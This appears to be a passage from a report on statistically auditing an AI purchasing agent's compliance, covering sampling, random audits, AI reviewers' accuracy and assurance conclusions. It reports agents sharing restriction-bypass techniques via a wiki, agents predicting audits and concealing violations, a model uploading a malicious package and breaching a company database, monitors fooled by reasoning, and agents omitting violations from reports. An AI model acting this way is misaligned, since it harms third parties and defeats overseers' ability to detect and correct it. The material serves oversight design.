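Orders from one run share a context. If the agent mistakes an unapproved supplier for an approved one early in a run, it may buy from that supplier fifteen times before the run ends. The examiner then learns little more from testing all fifteen orders than from testing one.

This affects the sample size if the examiner selects whole runs, which is convenient because understanding one order often means reading the run around it. A standard statistical measure of the cost is the design effect:

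Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of orders tested per run. The correlation ρ measures how much more alike two orders from the same run are than two from different runs. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if all orders in a run share the same result. The examiner multiplies the ordinary sample size by the design effect. The purchasing agent placed 48,000 orders in 1,200 runs, an average of 40 per run, so a plan that would need 299 independent orders becomes:

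| Orders tested per run | ρ | Design effect | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 299 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 419 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1,466 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 6,130 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 11,960 |

The formula is only a rough guide when violations are very rare, because the examiner has almost no data for estimating ρ. If all 12 bad orders came from one run, testing the roughly 1,480 orders in 37 randomly chosen runs would have a 3% chance of including that run. Picking 1,480 orders individually from the whole population would have about a 31% chance of including at least one bad order.

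A simple random sample of individual orders avoids the problem if the conclusion is only about this quarter's orders, because the formulas for such samples hold however the violations cluster. But examiners and readers often want to know how the agent tends to behave, and for that question 12 violations from one mistake are closer to one observation than to 12. One solution is to sample whole runs instead of individual orders. If the examiner checks 264 randomly chosen runs out of 1,200 and finds no violations, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 12 of the 1,200 runs contained a violation.

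Separate runs may not be independent either. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes agents on a web-lookup task that were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers and shared techniques for bypassing their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the "wiki incident". Every agent that reads a posted technique may use it, so a thousand runs can repeat a single discovery. An examiner should look for shared memory, files, accounts and message boards before treating runs as independent, and treat runs connected by them as one cluster. If every run belongs to the same cluster, a larger sample gives a better count for the quarter but reveals little about how the agents would behave without the shared messages.

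### Keeping the selection secret

The examiner should draw the sample with a random number generator rather than ask an AI agent to pick. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), researchers told models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. When the requests had no identifiers, four models selected none of 384. In another test, the requests had identifiers, and the models chose review in 78 of 2,304 answers. All 78 fit a simple rule, such as choosing request numbers divisible by 100. The researchers had designed the identifiers to expose such rules, so this rate doesn't show how often models would select ordinary requests. But someone who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could avoid review.

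The audited agent must not be able to predict the selection either. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, study audits that check a random share ε of an agent's episodes and weight each audited result by 1/ε, the same weighting as in a stratified sample. They measure how well the agent can tell before acting whether an audit is under way, on a scale D from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). In the worst case, the estimate understates the agent's violation rate by:

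(1 − ε) × D

If 20% of episodes are audited and the agent always knows which ones, the audits can underestimate the violation rate by as much as 80 percentage points. In a simulation of this case, the agent attempted violations in 79.2% of 500 episodes, but the audits gave an estimated rate of 0.0%, with a 95% upper bound of 6.1%. Auditing a larger share of episodes reduces the error, but the bound remains invalid.

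Zhu and colleagues got GPT-4.1 mini to exploit a visible audit notice by planting an instruction to do so in the text it read, but they have not established that models would do this unprompted. For past actions, an examiner can prevent this by choosing the sample afterwards, because an agent can't react to a selection that nobody has made yet. The purchasing agent's examiner, for example, can draw the July to September sample in October. A company loses this protection if it always audits the first week of the month, because the agent could predict which actions will be tested.

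### Random audits of an agent that can conceal

Audits can also change what an agent does. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this with an economic model. An agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal. Concealment lowers the agent's payoff but makes detection less likely. The provider, the company that sets the agent's training objective, chooses the size of the penalty and commits in advance to a lottery that determines how it will check the agent's work. The agent knows the odds and picks the option with the highest payoff. Agents come in different types, and the provider wants to deter all of them from unauthorised actions.

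An old result in the economics of crime is that a large enough penalty can make up for rare inspections. With people, limited wealth restricts how large the penalty can be. An AI agent's penalty is part of its training objective, so the provider can make it as large as it likes. Under the model, rare random audits deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence of a violation survives concealment, the agent cannot learn before acting whether the action will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

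The audit probability needed for deterrence is:

audit probability = (1 / penalty) × the largest value of (net gain from violating / chance that an audit detects it)

The ratio is largest at the level of concealment that is hardest to deter, so audits frequent enough to deter a violation at that level also deter violations at every other level. Suppose a violation gains the agent 20 points and the penalty is 100. If the agent acts openly, an audit detects the violation 90% of the time. The agent can give up 8 points to conceal the violation, which cuts the detection rate to 30%. It gains nothing extra by complying.

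| Audit probability | Gain from violating openly | Gain from concealing | Agent's choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 − 9 = 11 | 20 − 8 − 3 = 9 | Violate openly | 9% |
| 20% | 20 − 18 = 2 | 20 − 8 − 6 = 6 | Violate and conceal | 6% |
| 50% | 20 − 45 = −25 | 20 − 8 − 15 = −3 | Comply | – |

When the audit rate doubles from 10% to 20%, agents still commit the violation, but concealing it becomes worthwhile. If 1,000 agents face this choice, all 1,000 violate at either rate, and the number caught falls from 90 to 60. A company tracking only detections would see what looks like a one-third improvement. In the model, stronger auditing also deters agents with less to gain, and the catch rate falls only if concealment reduces detection by more than the extra audits increase it.

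In this example, deterrence requires audits at least 40% of the time, since (20 − 8) / 0.3 is 40 and the penalty is 100. With a penalty of 1,000, audits 4% of the time would be enough. If the agent could erase all the evidence for 8 points, the chance of detection would be zero, and no penalty or audit rate would deter it. The provider would have to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from violating, for example by giving credit for stopping. Records written outside the agent's control are harder to erase, so they help deter violations as well as preserve evidence for the examiner.

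Rare audits with severe penalties are also the most vulnerable to an agent that can learn in advance whether it will be audited. Suppose the agent can give up 2 points to learn this, and violates openly only when no audit is coming. If an unaudited violation gains it 20 points, its expected gain is 20 × (1 − audit probability) − 2, which is positive whenever the audit probability is below 90%, regardless of the penalty.

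Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an AI agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may give up nothing of its own when it uses the provider's resources to conceal them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports a training experiment that held the expected fine constant and varied how often audits occurred. Rare, severe audits, at a 2% probability, barely improved the share of comparisons the model won before a judge (0.672, against 0.666 with no audits), although they halved an index of rent-seeking. More frequent, milder audits did better. The rare large fines produced extreme training signals, so a few fined samples dominated each update. An agent shaped by training learns from the penalties it receives, and may never behave like the calculating agent in Gans and Holden's model. An outside examiner has even less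 influence, since a finding about last quarter changes the agent's incentives only if the company acts on it.

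## Judging whether a single action complied

The examiner can use coded rules, people or AI models to compare each selected order with the criteria and decide whether it complied, broke a rule or is undecidable. These three fail in different ways, so a large examination will usually combine them.

### Coded rules, people and AI reviewers

A coded rule is a program that compares fields in the records. It can check all 47,700 orders against the supplier list in seconds, and it gives the same answer every time. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a set of these rules raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations per test case, at negligible cost compared with a single call to a model. However, the test assumed that software had extracted the relevant facts from the conversations without error. Real records are messier, and if a manager typed an approval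 into a comments box instead of the approval form, a coded rule will report it as missing.

A coded rule also checks only for what its author thought of. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole sequence breaks the policy, as the two chair orders did.

A person can read two purchase requests and judge whether they served the same need, and can notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. But at five minutes each, reading all 47,700 orders would take 3,975 hours, or about two working years. People also disagree. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two annotators judged whether agents had broken policies in 30 runs of the ClawsBench benchmark and disagreed on three runs, which is a lot given that the final labels contained only five violations.

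Reviewers also lose attention, particularly when almost every action complies. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system tend to become slow, disengaged and prone to approving by reflex. They suggest checking for this among people who approve an agent's actions by measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal, and by occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal. An examiner can test reviewers the same way by inserting a few altered orders. Reviewers can also be too quick to assume that an automated warning is mistaken. Anthropic found that people had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments, which left those environments in use for longer.

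An AI reviewer can apply a semantic rule such as "discloses no identifying information" to every message and write a reason for each verdict. Longer records cost more to review. Accuracy varies so much between tasks that the examiner has to measure it for each rule.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy:

Sensitivity = violations that the judge flags ÷ all violations

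Specificity = compliant actions that the judge passes ÷ all compliant actions

Evaluating a judge requires both sensitivity and specificity, because a judge that flags every action has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Researchers usually treat human labels as the correct answers when measuring them.

In *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge checked a flight-booking agent against four rules that need some interpretation, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labelled the same cases and agreed on 207 of 208.

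| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge flagged it | 38 | 121 |
| AI judge passed it | 4 | 44 |

The judge's sensitivity was 90% (38 of 42), but specificity was only 27% (44 of 165). On the confirmation rule, none of its flags were right. The judge gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when rerun on the same conversations, so asking an AI reviewer twice is a poor test of whether it is right.

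Other AI reviewers miss violations instead. On the 30 ClawsBench runs, a committee of three frontier models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) found one of the five violations. It agreed with the human reviewers on 24 of the 30 runs, one fewer than a judge who passed every run would have.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

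Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On ClawsBench it was 0.52 between the two people and 0.14 between the people and the committee. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a coded check and an AI judge both assessed whether agents' answers were based on their tool records. The coded check approved 20.9% of answers and the AI judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of answers, but two judges approving at random at those rates would agree on about 75.4%, so kappa was only 0.09.

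AI reviewers do much better on narrow factual questions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), an AI judge matched people's labels 92% to 98% of the time on questions such as whether one agent had carried out or refused another's request. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement between AI judges and people on specific checks of coding agents, such as which files they had read. The AI judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result. An examiner should therefore break a rule into small questions. "Do these two purchase requests name the same office?" is likely to get a more reliable answer than "Did the agent follow the purchasing policy?"

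An AI judge can also notice a problem but have no suitable category to record it under. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI judge built into a live ordering agent for a coffee brand. The judge could score only the agent's understanding of what the customer wanted, its brand voice and its personalisation. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the confirmation of orders, 113 of them under brand voice. The notes blocked nothing, because the system's pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. In one batch of 100 conversations, that check failed none, while people found 23 distinct defects. An examiner can avoid this by giving the AI judge a category for each rule and one for anything else, and by having a person read everything recorded under them.

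### A two-stage review

The usual compromise between cost and accuracy is to screen everything cheaply and then read the suspicious cases closely. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

1. For each rule, the examiner writes down what counts as a violation and what evidence settles doubtful cases. The examiner tries these instructions on orders from before July, revises them, and then freezes them.
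2. A screen checks every order. Coded rules test suppliers and approvals, and an AI model reads the purchase requests for signs of splitting. The screen should flag an order on slight suspicion, because the next stage can drop a false alarm but never sees an order that the screen passed.
3. A closer reader, either a person or a stronger AI model, goes back to the original records for each flagged order and looks for evidence on both sides. The reader gives a verdict (complied, exception or undecidable), a short reason, and a pointer to the exact evidence. For example: "Exception to prior approval. Order for 6,200 euros placed on 9 August at 14:02; approval log, entry 881, is timed 16:40."
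4. A person opens the evidence behind every exception. A second person judges some of the flagged orders without seeing the first verdict, and the two settle any differences in writing.
5. The examiner tests the screen by having people judge a random sample of the orders it passed, and by planting known violations in a copy of the records.

The pointer in step 3 lets someone else check the verdict. If a record exists that the agent did not write, the pointer should lead there, because AI readers tend to overestimate how much of their evidence is independent of the agent's own words.

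Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, followed a similar sequence to find faults in AI tests. They wrote scoring guides, developed AI scanners on one set of transcripts, froze the scanners, and compared their results with people's judgements on another set. Because clear faults were rare, they also created artificial ones for the development set. Scores run from 0 (no evidence) through 1 (ambiguous evidence) and 2 (a clear fault) to 3 (a clear fault that affects the result). When judging an agent's conduct, it would be better to record certainty and seriousness separately, because a possible fraud may matter more than a proven clerical slip.

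Suppose the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and 12 of the 47,700 orders are violations. On average, it will produce these results:

| | Violations | Compliant orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.8 | 476.9 | 487.7 |
| Passed | 1.2 | 47,211.1 | 47,212.3 |

The screen flags about 488 orders, of which about 11 are real violations. Nearly 98% of the flags are false alarms, even though the screen correctly clears about 99% of compliant orders, because compliant orders outnumber violations by almost 4,000 to one. At five minutes per order, the screen still cuts human review from 3,975 hours to about 41.

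If the closer reader is an AI model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% on the flagged orders, it will report about 20 exceptions. Only half of them will be real, so people still have to check them. The estimate assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same model does both.

The screen will probably also miss a violation, since the chance that it flags all 12 is 28% if its misses are independent. Checking a few hundred of the passed orders at random is very unlikely to find the one or two violations it missed, so the planted violations are a more useful test.

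Screening long runs against many rules can take a lot of computation, because an AI reviewer normally rereads the whole run for each rule. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model write one short factual account of each run without seeing any rules, then used only that account for later checks. Checking a run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 240,000 for rereading it each time. For a single rule, writing the account first used slightly more tokens than rereading. On the main rule sets, checks based on the accounts were at least as accurate as rereading with the same model. But the accounts left out evidence from long tool outputs and message contents, so they suit screening better than the closer reading.

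### Correcting the violation rate for the judge's errors

Sometimes the examiner wants an estimate of how often the agent breaks a rule, without having people check every flag. The raw share of flagged orders is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

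true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To use this correction, people label a random subset of the orders, and the examiner calculates the AI reviewer's sensitivity and specificity from those labels. The people should not see the AI's verdicts first, since these could sway them. If the AI reviewer flags 9.9% of orders and has the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity as before, the corrected rate is (0.099 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 10%.

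The correction works well here because violations are common. When they are rare, a tiny error in the estimated specificity overwhelms the result:

| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected rate if 9.9% of orders are flagged | Corrected number of violations if 488 of 47,700 orders are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 9.9% | −41 |
| 99.0% | 10.0% | 12 |
| 99.1% | 10.1% | 66 |

People could not realistically label enough orders to determine which row is right. In a random subset of 1,000 orders, the AI reviewer would raise about 10 false alarms, which gives a 95% confidence interval for specificity of about 98.2% to 99.5%. Across that range, the corrected number of violations runs from about −420 to 280. The subset would also have a 78% chance of containing no violations, in which case it could not be used to estimate sensitivity.

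*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, based its specificity estimate for one catalogue on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false.

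The formula is also unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator approaches zero. For the flight-booking judge, the denominator would be about 0.17, which multiplies any error in the numerator by almost six. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the violation rate that people found in the labelled subset and adjusts it by the difference between the AI judge's flag rates on the full set and on the subset. This avoids the small denominator but still helps little if the labelled subset contains no violations.

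For the purchasing agent, it is simpler to have people read all 488 flagged orders. That removes the false alarms, so the count only needs correcting for missed violations. If people confirm 11 violations and the screen's sensitivity is 90%, the estimate is 11 / 0.9, or about 12. If the sensitivity is 50%, the estimate is 22. Sensitivity can be estimated from the planted violations, but the result will be too high if they are easier to spot than real ones. And if the screen flags nothing, the estimate is zero however many violations it missed, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues describe for the ordering agent.

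*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted scope, reports its more certain evidence separately. Coded checks establish some violations first, and an AI judge then reviews the runs in which they established none. The main result gives the violation rate from the coded checks as a lower bound, alongside the combined rate from the checks and the judge, uncorrected for the judge's errors. The corrected rate appears only as a test of how much those errors could matter. An examiner could present an uncertain estimate in the same way.

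If a judge misses some violations, a clean result requires a larger sample. Testing 59 orders was enough to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more when every test was accurate. Under Mohl and colleagues' assumptions, it takes about 75 orders if people catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if an AI scanner catches half of them.

### Judging by actions, by stated reasons or by both

An agent's transcript often includes its reasoning, which can explain an odd action but can also mislead readers. Anthropic found this when it tested its monitors on the incident it considers its most serious. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, its reasoning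 described the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic ran an AI monitor, built to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, over the transcript. When the transcript included the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated and the activity as permitted. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

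The opposite happened with an internal research model that had broken into another organisation's systems. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, since the harm was hard to detect from the actions alone. These results come from one monitor and a handful of incidents, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but they show that neither view of a transcript is safe to use alone.

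A sensible approach is to have two reviewers judge each action. One sees the instructions, the actions and outside records but not the agent's reasoning, and the other sees everything. If either flags the action, it goes to the closer reading. This takes more work, because two reviewers with 99% specificity and unrelated errors would raise about 950 false alarms among the purchasing agent's orders, instead of about 480 with one.

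During the closer reading, the agent's reasoning can justify further investigation, but it should not clear an action by itself. If the agent wrote "the manager approved this yesterday", the reviewer should check the approval log for that approval. A statement such as "I'll order half today so that nobody has to approve it" is evidence of splitting that the order records could not provide. The absence of such statements proves little, because models do not always write down the reasons for their actions.

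### When the agent misread its situation

Suppose the purchasing agent uses an old copy of the approved list and buys from a supplier that the company removed the day before. The order is still an exception, even though the agent did not intend to break the rule, because the rule depends on whether the supplier was on the list. Excusing mistakes would also make an agent look more compliant the more often it misread its instructions.

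The finding should still state the cause. If the company gave the agent the old list, the remedy is to fix the list. If the agent had the new list and ignored it, the company has a different problem. The examiner can determine the cause separately from whether there was a violation.

Intent affects the verdict only if the rule refers to it, as the original ban on splitting orders *to stay below the limit* does. If the parties agreed that a match is only a reason to investigate further, the examiner needs evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

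An agent's own account is weak evidence of what it believed. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic had changed its view after several further tests. In one, it showed the tool outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly but that the context of the task biased its reading.

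Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers, but later this fell almost to zero. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note (27% of the time, compared with 13% normally). Such answers can reveal contradictions, but they are not reliable reports of what the model believed at the time. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations and found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which it considers inconclusive on their own.

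An examiner can test what influenced a model's actions by re-running it from an earlier point. The examiner restores the transcript up to that point, changes one piece of information, lets the model continue many times, and compares the results with runs from the unedited transcript. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A mistaken belief therefore does not fully explain the model's actions, because it often continued even when it recognised that the target might be real.

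Re-running can also show whether good behaviour was typical. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic re-ran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

These experiments are limited because the restored transcript already contains the agent's earlier behaviour, which may lead it to continue in the same way, and because the edits and simulated tool results may look unnatural. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of the outputs, so it has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

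To test whether the old list caused the order from the removed supplier, the examiner would need the same version of the model, its saved context and a simulated purchasing system, so that the re-runs do not place real orders. The examiner could run the agent 100 times with the old list and 100 times with the current one. If the agent chooses the removed supplier 90 times with the old list and twice with the current one, the old list probably caused the violation. If it chooses that supplier 90 times with the old list and 85 times with the current one, it would probably have bought from that supplier even with the current list. The original order is an exception in both cases.

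## Moving from findings to an overall conclusion

The examiner now has verdicts on the orders that someone read, an automated check of the others, and 300 orders with too few records to judge fully. A lender or an audit committee wants to know whether the agent kept to its mandate from July to September. Counting verdicts is not enough to answer that question, because the same count can disprove one overall claim and support another.

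### Absolute and rate-based claims

"Every order complied" is an absolute claim, so one exception makes it false. "At least 99% of orders complied" is a rate-based claim that allows up to 480 violations among 48,000 orders.

An absolute claim suits a requirement where a single breach could do serious or permanent damage, such as a ban on paying sanctioned suppliers. A rate is better for routine requirements, such as putting the right cost code on each order, where the company can correct mistakes later and readers mainly want to know whether the process works.

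An absolute claim is more useful when it is narrow, because one about a whole mandate will probably fail over something trivial, which tells readers little. For example, a program can check the claim "no order went to a supplier under sanctions" for all 48,000 orders, including the 300 without usable records, because the payment ledger shows the supplier for each one.

The strictness of a claim is separate from the level of assurance an examiner gives about it. An examiner can never give absolute assurance, but can give reasonable assurance even when the claim is absolute.

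### Why averages hide severe violations

A compliance rate treats a late approval and a leaked contract as one violation each. Weighting violations by severity helps less than it might seem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety as:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Suppose one agent has 40 low-severity late approvals in 10,000 tasks, and another has 10 high-severity leaks of confidential contracts in 10,000 tasks. Both score 0.999, because the scale treats one leaked contract as equal to four late approvals. Giving high severity a larger weight relative to low would raise that number, but enough late approvals would still equal a leak.

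Rabanser and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also reporting frequency and severity separately. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. An examiner can go further by describing each severe violation individually and using rates only for routine ones.

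### Materiality when the harm is not money

Under the IAASB's rules, a departure is material if, alone or together with other departures, it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended users. The threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what those users need to know rather than on how much work the examiner does.

In an audit of accounts, the examiner can often start from a sum of money when judging how much a finding matters. But an agent's 20-euro order that discloses a patient's illness may matter more than a 20,000-euro order that was approved late. The IAASB's non-monetary factors include how many people the matter affects, whether it breaks a law, how serious its consequences are, and whether it was deliberate. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* for compliance engagements adds whether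 a breach was a one-off or systemic, how much it interests regulators and the public, and whether the organisation has a robust system for finding and correcting breaches.

These factors can distinguish violations that look alike in a table. Suppose the agent splits two purchases of the same value, the first because it did not notice an earlier order and the second after writing a plan in its transcript to avoid asking for approval. If the agreed criterion treats every match as an exception, both are exceptions, but the second is more likely to be material because a lender would reasonably worry about what else the agent might avoid.

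Small violations can also be material together. One order with a missing cost code would not change a lender's decision, but 9,000 of them might mean that the company does not know what its departments spend. However, breaking one rule out of ten does not automatically make the whole result non-compliant. The IAASB leaves that to the examiner's judgement, based on how significant the broken rule is and how it relates to the others. Since this judgement can decide the conclusion, the examiner should find out what the users care about, then write down the main thresholds before seeing the results.

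### The four forms of conclusion

An unmodified conclusion states that the agent complied in all material respects. A qualified conclusion states that it complied except for a problem described in the report. An adverse conclusion states that it did not comply. In a disclaimer, the examiner gives no conclusion because too much evidence is missing. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705* (2026), revised in May, keeps the last three as the modified opinions in audits of accounts.

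The choice of overall conclusion depends on whether the problem is material and whether it is pervasive. The IAASB defines a problem as pervasive if it extends beyond specific parts of the subject or affects a part that makes up a substantial proportion of the whole. Violations in one department would usually not be pervasive unless that department places most of the orders.

The AUASB's compliance standard applies these tests as follows. The examples are for the purchasing agent:

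| | Not material | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Unmodified: a few approvals came minutes late | Qualified: the agent ignored the supplier list for one small department | Adverse: the agent bought without approval across the company all quarter |
| Missing evidence | Unmodified: records are missing for three small orders | Qualified: records are missing for one week | Disclaimer: records are missing for July and August |

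A missing record belongs in the second row only if the examiner cannot get the evidence another way. If suppliers' confirmations show when the agent placed the orders, losing the agent's own timestamps does not limit the conclusion about approvals.

The agent may have complied perfectly even when the examiner issues a disclaimer, so a disclaimer is not a milder adverse conclusion. If the examiner knows of material violations and also lacks important evidence, the IAASB requires the report to describe both, so a company can't use a disclaimer to hide the violations.

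An examiner can also give separate conclusions on separate parts of the subject. For the purchasing agent, one conclusion for each rule would often be clearer than a single "except for" conclusion covering three different problems.

### How these forms relate to supported, contradicted and undecidable

Zhao's three verdicts on whether *every* action complied are not assurance opinions, so they do not match the professional forms one to one. Once an independent examiner has also judged materiality and sampling risk, each verdict is compatible with the following conclusions on whether the agent complied in all material respects:

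| Verdict on "every order complied" | Possible conclusions |
|---|---|
| Supported | Unmodified |
| Contradicted | Unmodified if the violations are immaterial; otherwise qualified or adverse |
| Undecidable | Unmodified if the missing evidence could not hide anything material; otherwise qualified or a disclaimer |

The second row applies only when the evidence is otherwise sufficient. One proven violation is enough for "contradicted" even if half the records are missing, but the examiner would still have to consider a disclaimer because of the missing half.

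A rate-based claim needs its own decision rule. Contradicting "at least 99% complied" takes more than 480 established violations. If support comes from a random sample, a test at 95% confidence can return "supported" for a false claim up to 5% of the time, so the examiner should give the confidence level with the result. Under Zhao's model, a sound rule never makes this error.

### The purchasing agent's result

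In the two-stage review, the automated screen flagged 488 of the 47,700 recorded orders and passed the other 47,212. If people read all 488 and confirm 11 exceptions, the conclusion "every order complied" is false, whatever further testing finds.

To test "at least 99% complied", the examiner can start by assuming the worst about the 300 unrecorded orders:

| | Orders |
|---|---|
| Violations allowed among 48,000 orders | 480 |
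| Unrecorded orders, all counted as violations | −300 |
| Exceptions confirmed among the flagged orders | −11 |
| Violations allowed among the 47,212 unflagged orders | 169 |

The examiner now needs evidence that the unflagged orders contain fewer than 169 violations. (Exactly 169 would still satisfy the claim, so this is one order stricter than necessary.) By the sample-size formula for a clean result, that takes a random sample of 836 orders with no exceptions, at 95% confidence:

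ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 169/47,212) ≈ 836

Reading the sample takes about 70 hours at five minutes per order, on top of 41 hours for the flagged orders. If the screen missed only one or two violations, the sample has at least a 96% chance of containing none.

If the sample contains one exception, the upper bound rises to about 270 violations and the sample no longer supports the claim, though this does not show that the claim is false. An examiner who wants to allow for one exception should plan from the start to read about 1,325 orders.

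The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The population is complete.** If another 100 orders might have gone through a different department's card, and the examiner counts those as violations too, the required sample rises to about 2,020. With 171 such orders, the claim cannot be supported at all.
- **People judge the orders correctly.** If readers catch only 80% of the violations in the sample, it has to grow to about 1,045 orders. The calculation also assumes that they cleared the other 477 flagged orders correctly.
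- **The sample is random.** The examiner draws individual orders from all 47,212, after the quarter has ended, and fixes the sample size beforehand.
- **Missing orders do not create extra violations elsewhere.** An unrecorded order might turn a later, recorded order into part of a split purchase. The examiner has to assign any such violation to the unrecorded order, which the calculation already counts.

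Even if the sample is clean, the 99% claim covers all orders and all three rules together. Suppose 10 of the 11 confirmed exceptions lacked prior approval. Only 1,920 orders were large enough to need it, so a 99% claim about that rule allows at most 19 violations. Adding the four unrecorded orders known to lack approval makes 14 violations, or 0.7%. Another six unrecorded orders may have been approved too late, and counting them all would make 20, just over 1%. The evidence therefore supports the claim about orders as a whole but can't settle the one about approvals.

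Neither rate determines the form of the conclusion. If the 11 exceptions are minor and the unrecorded orders are small, an unmodified conclusion may be justified. If the unrecorded orders include some of the quarter's largest purchases, the conclusion is more likely to be qualified to exclude any violations that the missing records might have shown. A single payment to a sanctioned supplier could also require a qualification, whatever the overall rate.

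### Who bears the burden of missing records

Counting all 300 unrecorded orders as violations may seem unfair to the company. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation.

The main argument for counting a missing record against the examined company is that the company decides what to log and how to store it, and would otherwise have an incentive to lose the records of bad orders. Auditors already follow this reasoning when they treat a sampled item they cannot test as a deviation.

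An agent's failure to mention a violation is not neutral evidence either. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking rules in simulated work. Six models with many violations disclosed the violation in only 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 judged runs, while the other six disclosed it in most of theirs. But these results only cover what agents write in their reports, and a gap in a log can have causes unrelated to the agent.

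On that basis, the opposing argument treats a missing record, such as the lost hour of the server's log in Zhao's email case, as a separate finding about record-keeping. A company that mistakes a missing record for a violation may replace its agent when it should have fixed its storage.

Reporting 300 violations for the purchasing agent would be false, because the payment ledger and the approval log show that at least 98 of those orders complied with all three rules.

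Each argument is right about a different statement. A company that wants support for "at least 99% complied" should have to show it, so the examiner counts whatever the company cannot document as noncompliant. Someone who says the agent broke a rule should also have to show it, and a missing record is not enough to do so.

Election auditors make the same distinction. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) considers audits that check an announced winner against randomly drawn paper ballots. If auditors cannot find a drawn ballot, they treat it as whatever would most weaken the case for that winner. They do not conclude that the voter actually chose the loser. The paper proves that this rule keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result within the audit's stated limit, provided the auditors have an upper bound on the total number of ballots.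 *MERGE* (2024) applies the rule to ballots that the post delays or loses.
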